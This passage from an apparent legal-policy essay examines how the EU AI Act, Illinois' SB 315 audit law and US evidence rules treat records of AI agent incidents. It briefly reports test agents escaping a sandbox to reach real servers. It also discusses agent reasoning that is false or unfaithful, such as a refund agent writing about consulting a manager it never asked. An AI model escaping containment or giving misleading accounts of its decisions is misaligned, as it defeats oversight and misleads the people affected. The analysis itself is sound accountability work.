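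Article 73 also protects evidence. A provider must tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the AI system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A similar rule for the servers around OpenAI's agents might have preserved the message board that OpenAI wiped when it rebuilt Artifactory.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Küsters argues that the Hugging Face breach probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules because the main model involved was an unreleased prototype. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. Article 55's separate duty to report incidents covers the most capable general-purpose models only once they are on the market.

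His argument is strong for that model. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real servers. But the Act describes such testing as something a company plans, with objectives, a method and a defined scope. OpenAI meant its test to stay in a sandbox, so the agents' escape doesn't easily fit that description.

The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, the tests of Sol were no longer pre-release tests. Küsters wrote before METR and Redwood published their report and treated the case as involving an unreleased model.

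He contrasts this gap with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. This seems a better model for AI than a rule that applies only from release, because companies run their most dangerous tests before then. He suggests that the Commission could close the gap through guidance or a dedicated reporting channel.

### Illinois and the annual audit

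In 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, the biggest companies making the most advanced models. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits are annual and begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law, SB 315, also requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so the law can apply to some of the activity that the EU excludes.

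Law firms describe the audit's scope slightly differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with the law's section on frameworks, and Skadden adds an assessment of internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audit more broadly as an examination of model risks and mitigations. The quoted wording favours the narrower reading, under which the auditor would mainly check whether the developer has the required framework and follows it. The developer chooses most of the commitments in that framework.

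An auditor could still end up reading individual transcripts. If a developer promised in its framework that staff would review every severe alert within 30 minutes, the auditor could sample the alerts, check the review times and read the transcripts of the runs that triggered them. If the framework included no promises about monitoring agents, the auditor would have much less reason to request their transcripts. Wilson Sonsini reports that the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. METR and Redwood had no comparable right to materials at OpenAI.

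Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the report. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but AI safety has no standards as detailed and settled as those accountants use to check a company's finances, so the first audits may differ a good deal in depth. These rules wouldn't help the customer with the desk, because the retailer doesn't develop frontier models and a refused refund isn't a catastrophic risk.

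### Getting one transcript into an American court

Suppose the retailer also sells in the United States, where a large group of customers sue it in federal court over refused refunds. The file on one refusal contains the action log, the agent's written reasoning, and a summary of the agent's reasons that another model wrote six weeks later. The retailer has the original reasoning because it ran an open model.

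Whoever offers the file must authenticate it by providing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they claim. Two rules in force since 2017 let a qualified person do this with a written certificate instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which a technician can usually verify by comparing hashes. The other side must have a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

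An engineer could certify the action log by describing how the recorder works, and a hash published before the complaint would support the certificate. The engineer could also certify that the system accurately saved the agent's reasoning, but nobody could certify that the reasoning accurately explains the refusal.

Rule 901(b)(9), an older provision, blurs the distinction between a record's authenticity and its reliability, because it lets a party authenticate a record by showing that the process behind it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses this criticism. According to an October 2025 memo to the committee that drafts the evidence rules, abolishing the provision could cause problems for simple machine records.

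The next obstacle is the hearsay rule, under which courts generally exclude an out-of-court statement if a party offers it to prove that its content is true. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so courts have usually treated purely automatic output, such as the time of a database lookup, as outside the hearsay rule.

The action log also contains people's words, such as a courier's note about a late collection. Under the business-records exception, Rule 803(6), a court can admit such a note if someone with knowledge made it around the time of the event, as a regular practice of the business. The judge can still exclude it if the other side shows it is untrustworthy. The exception probably wouldn't cover a customer's account of the delay just because the retailer had filed it, since the customer wasn't working for the business.

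An agent's written reasoning doesn't fit these rules well. The business-records exception depends on a person with knowledge, and a model isn't a person, so the exception doesn't clearly apply to its text. For the same reason, a court might decide that the text isn't hearsay and doesn't need an exception. The reasoning could then be fairly easy to admit, even though nobody can cross-examine the model.

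The later summary is less likely to qualify as a business record. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a train driver's statement about an accident was not one, because the railway took such statements mainly for use in lawsuits. A summary that the retailer ordered after a complaint would face the same objection. The summary also gives an opinion about why the agent refused, and such opinions normally come from an expert witness. Under Rule 702, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied.

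### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 707 would apply the same test when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting.

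A year later, the committee decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May 2026 that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned a small conference in autumn 2026 to discuss the draft, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant because existing rules on experts deal with sophisticated computer analysis. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, told the committee that parties can already introduce AI evidence without a human expert, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth has the better argument, because Rule 702 governs expert testimony and a party can introduce a printout without a witness.

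Another objection, made in a public comment from WLF (2026), is that the words "machine-generated evidence", read literally, would cover any computer printout. Roth has suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. That wording would clearly cover the later summary and clearly exclude the time of a lookup. The agent's reasoning would be a borderline case, because it records the steps towards a decision but also contains conclusions about the refund policy.

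### Admitting a record and believing it

Once a judge admits a record, the jury decides how much weight to give it. A single passage in that record can be good evidence of one fact and poor evidence of another.

| Part of the file | Good evidence that | Weak evidence that |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | The agent looked up the policy and then sent the refusal | The agent consulted nobody, unless the log covers every channel |
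| Written reasoning | The agent wrote about a manager's exception before it refused | The 30-day limit caused the refusal |
| Later summary | Another model interpreted the file this way | The interpretation is correct |

The customers' lawyer could use the passage about the manager to argue that the retailer's own system had identified a way to grant the refund. This argument depends only on what the text says and when it was written. If the retailer used the reasoning to prove that the agent had simply applied the 30-day limit, an opposing expert could cite the hint experiments as a reason for doubt. The retailer would have no measure of how often its agent's written reasoning reflects how the agent actually decides refunds.

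An authentic record can also contain false information, as some of OpenAI's transcripts did in July. A certificate under Rule 902(13) might be correct about the recording system even though the entry shown to the jury is false.

Jurors may also give written reasoning too much weight because it reads like a person's candid account of a decision. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The retailer would do better to have an expert present the results of the 200 reruns and explain their method and margin of error.

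### Why a company might not keep everything

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. The AI Act leaves that law in place, and the six-month minimum for keeping logs in Article 19 does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. A retailer could justify keeping transcripts of disputed refunds until the dispute ends, but it would have more trouble justifying keeping every customer's messages indefinitely in case somebody sues.

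Sharif's first draft proposes a way to allow deletion from a sealed log. The log stores hashes instead of personal data, and a marker replaces each deleted entry to keep the chain intact. But if an entry is short and predictable, someone could work it out from its hash by guessing. If the entry contained only a refund amount in whole pounds, up to £1,000, anyone could hash all 1,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Adding secret random data to the entry before hashing would prevent this.

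Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit in an American federal court, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records, even if its normal schedule would delete them. If a judge finds that the company destroyed electronic records to keep them from an opponent, the judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The EU's AI Office can also order companies it supervises to keep data needed to check compliance.

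A company's records may help its opponents. In American litigation, each side can demand relevant material from the other if the burden of producing it is proportionate. If the refund agent wrote about asking a manager in its reasoning for 300 refusals but never asked one, those transcripts could be the customers' best evidence. The retailer's lawyers might therefore advise it, before any dispute arises, to stop storing the agent's reasoning. That could be lawful, but the board would lose its best chance to find and correct the pattern before the customers sued. It would also lose any transcripts that helped the retailer, such as those showing that an agent had made an honest mistake.

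Trade secrets are easier to protect. A transcript may contain the retailer's fraud rules or the model supplier's hidden instructions, but a judge can let only the lawyers and experts in the case see it. Illinois also lets developers redact what they publish if they keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

A company may also ask outside lawyers to direct the investigation so that its findings stay confidential. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to get legal advice, and a separate rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither would protect the agent's original transcripts, even if the company sent them to a lawyer, because the agent produced them in the ordinary course of business. If the lawyer commissioned an analysis of the transcripts for the lawsuit, that analysis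 would have a better claim to protection.

Even that protection can fail. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers had the security company Mandiant investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, largely because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also shared the report with regulators and its accountant.

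Directors who want a factual account of an incident that they can publish or show to a regulator should therefore commission it separately from their lawyers' advice. They should assume that customers suing the company will be able to read this account, and that it will have to match the transcripts.
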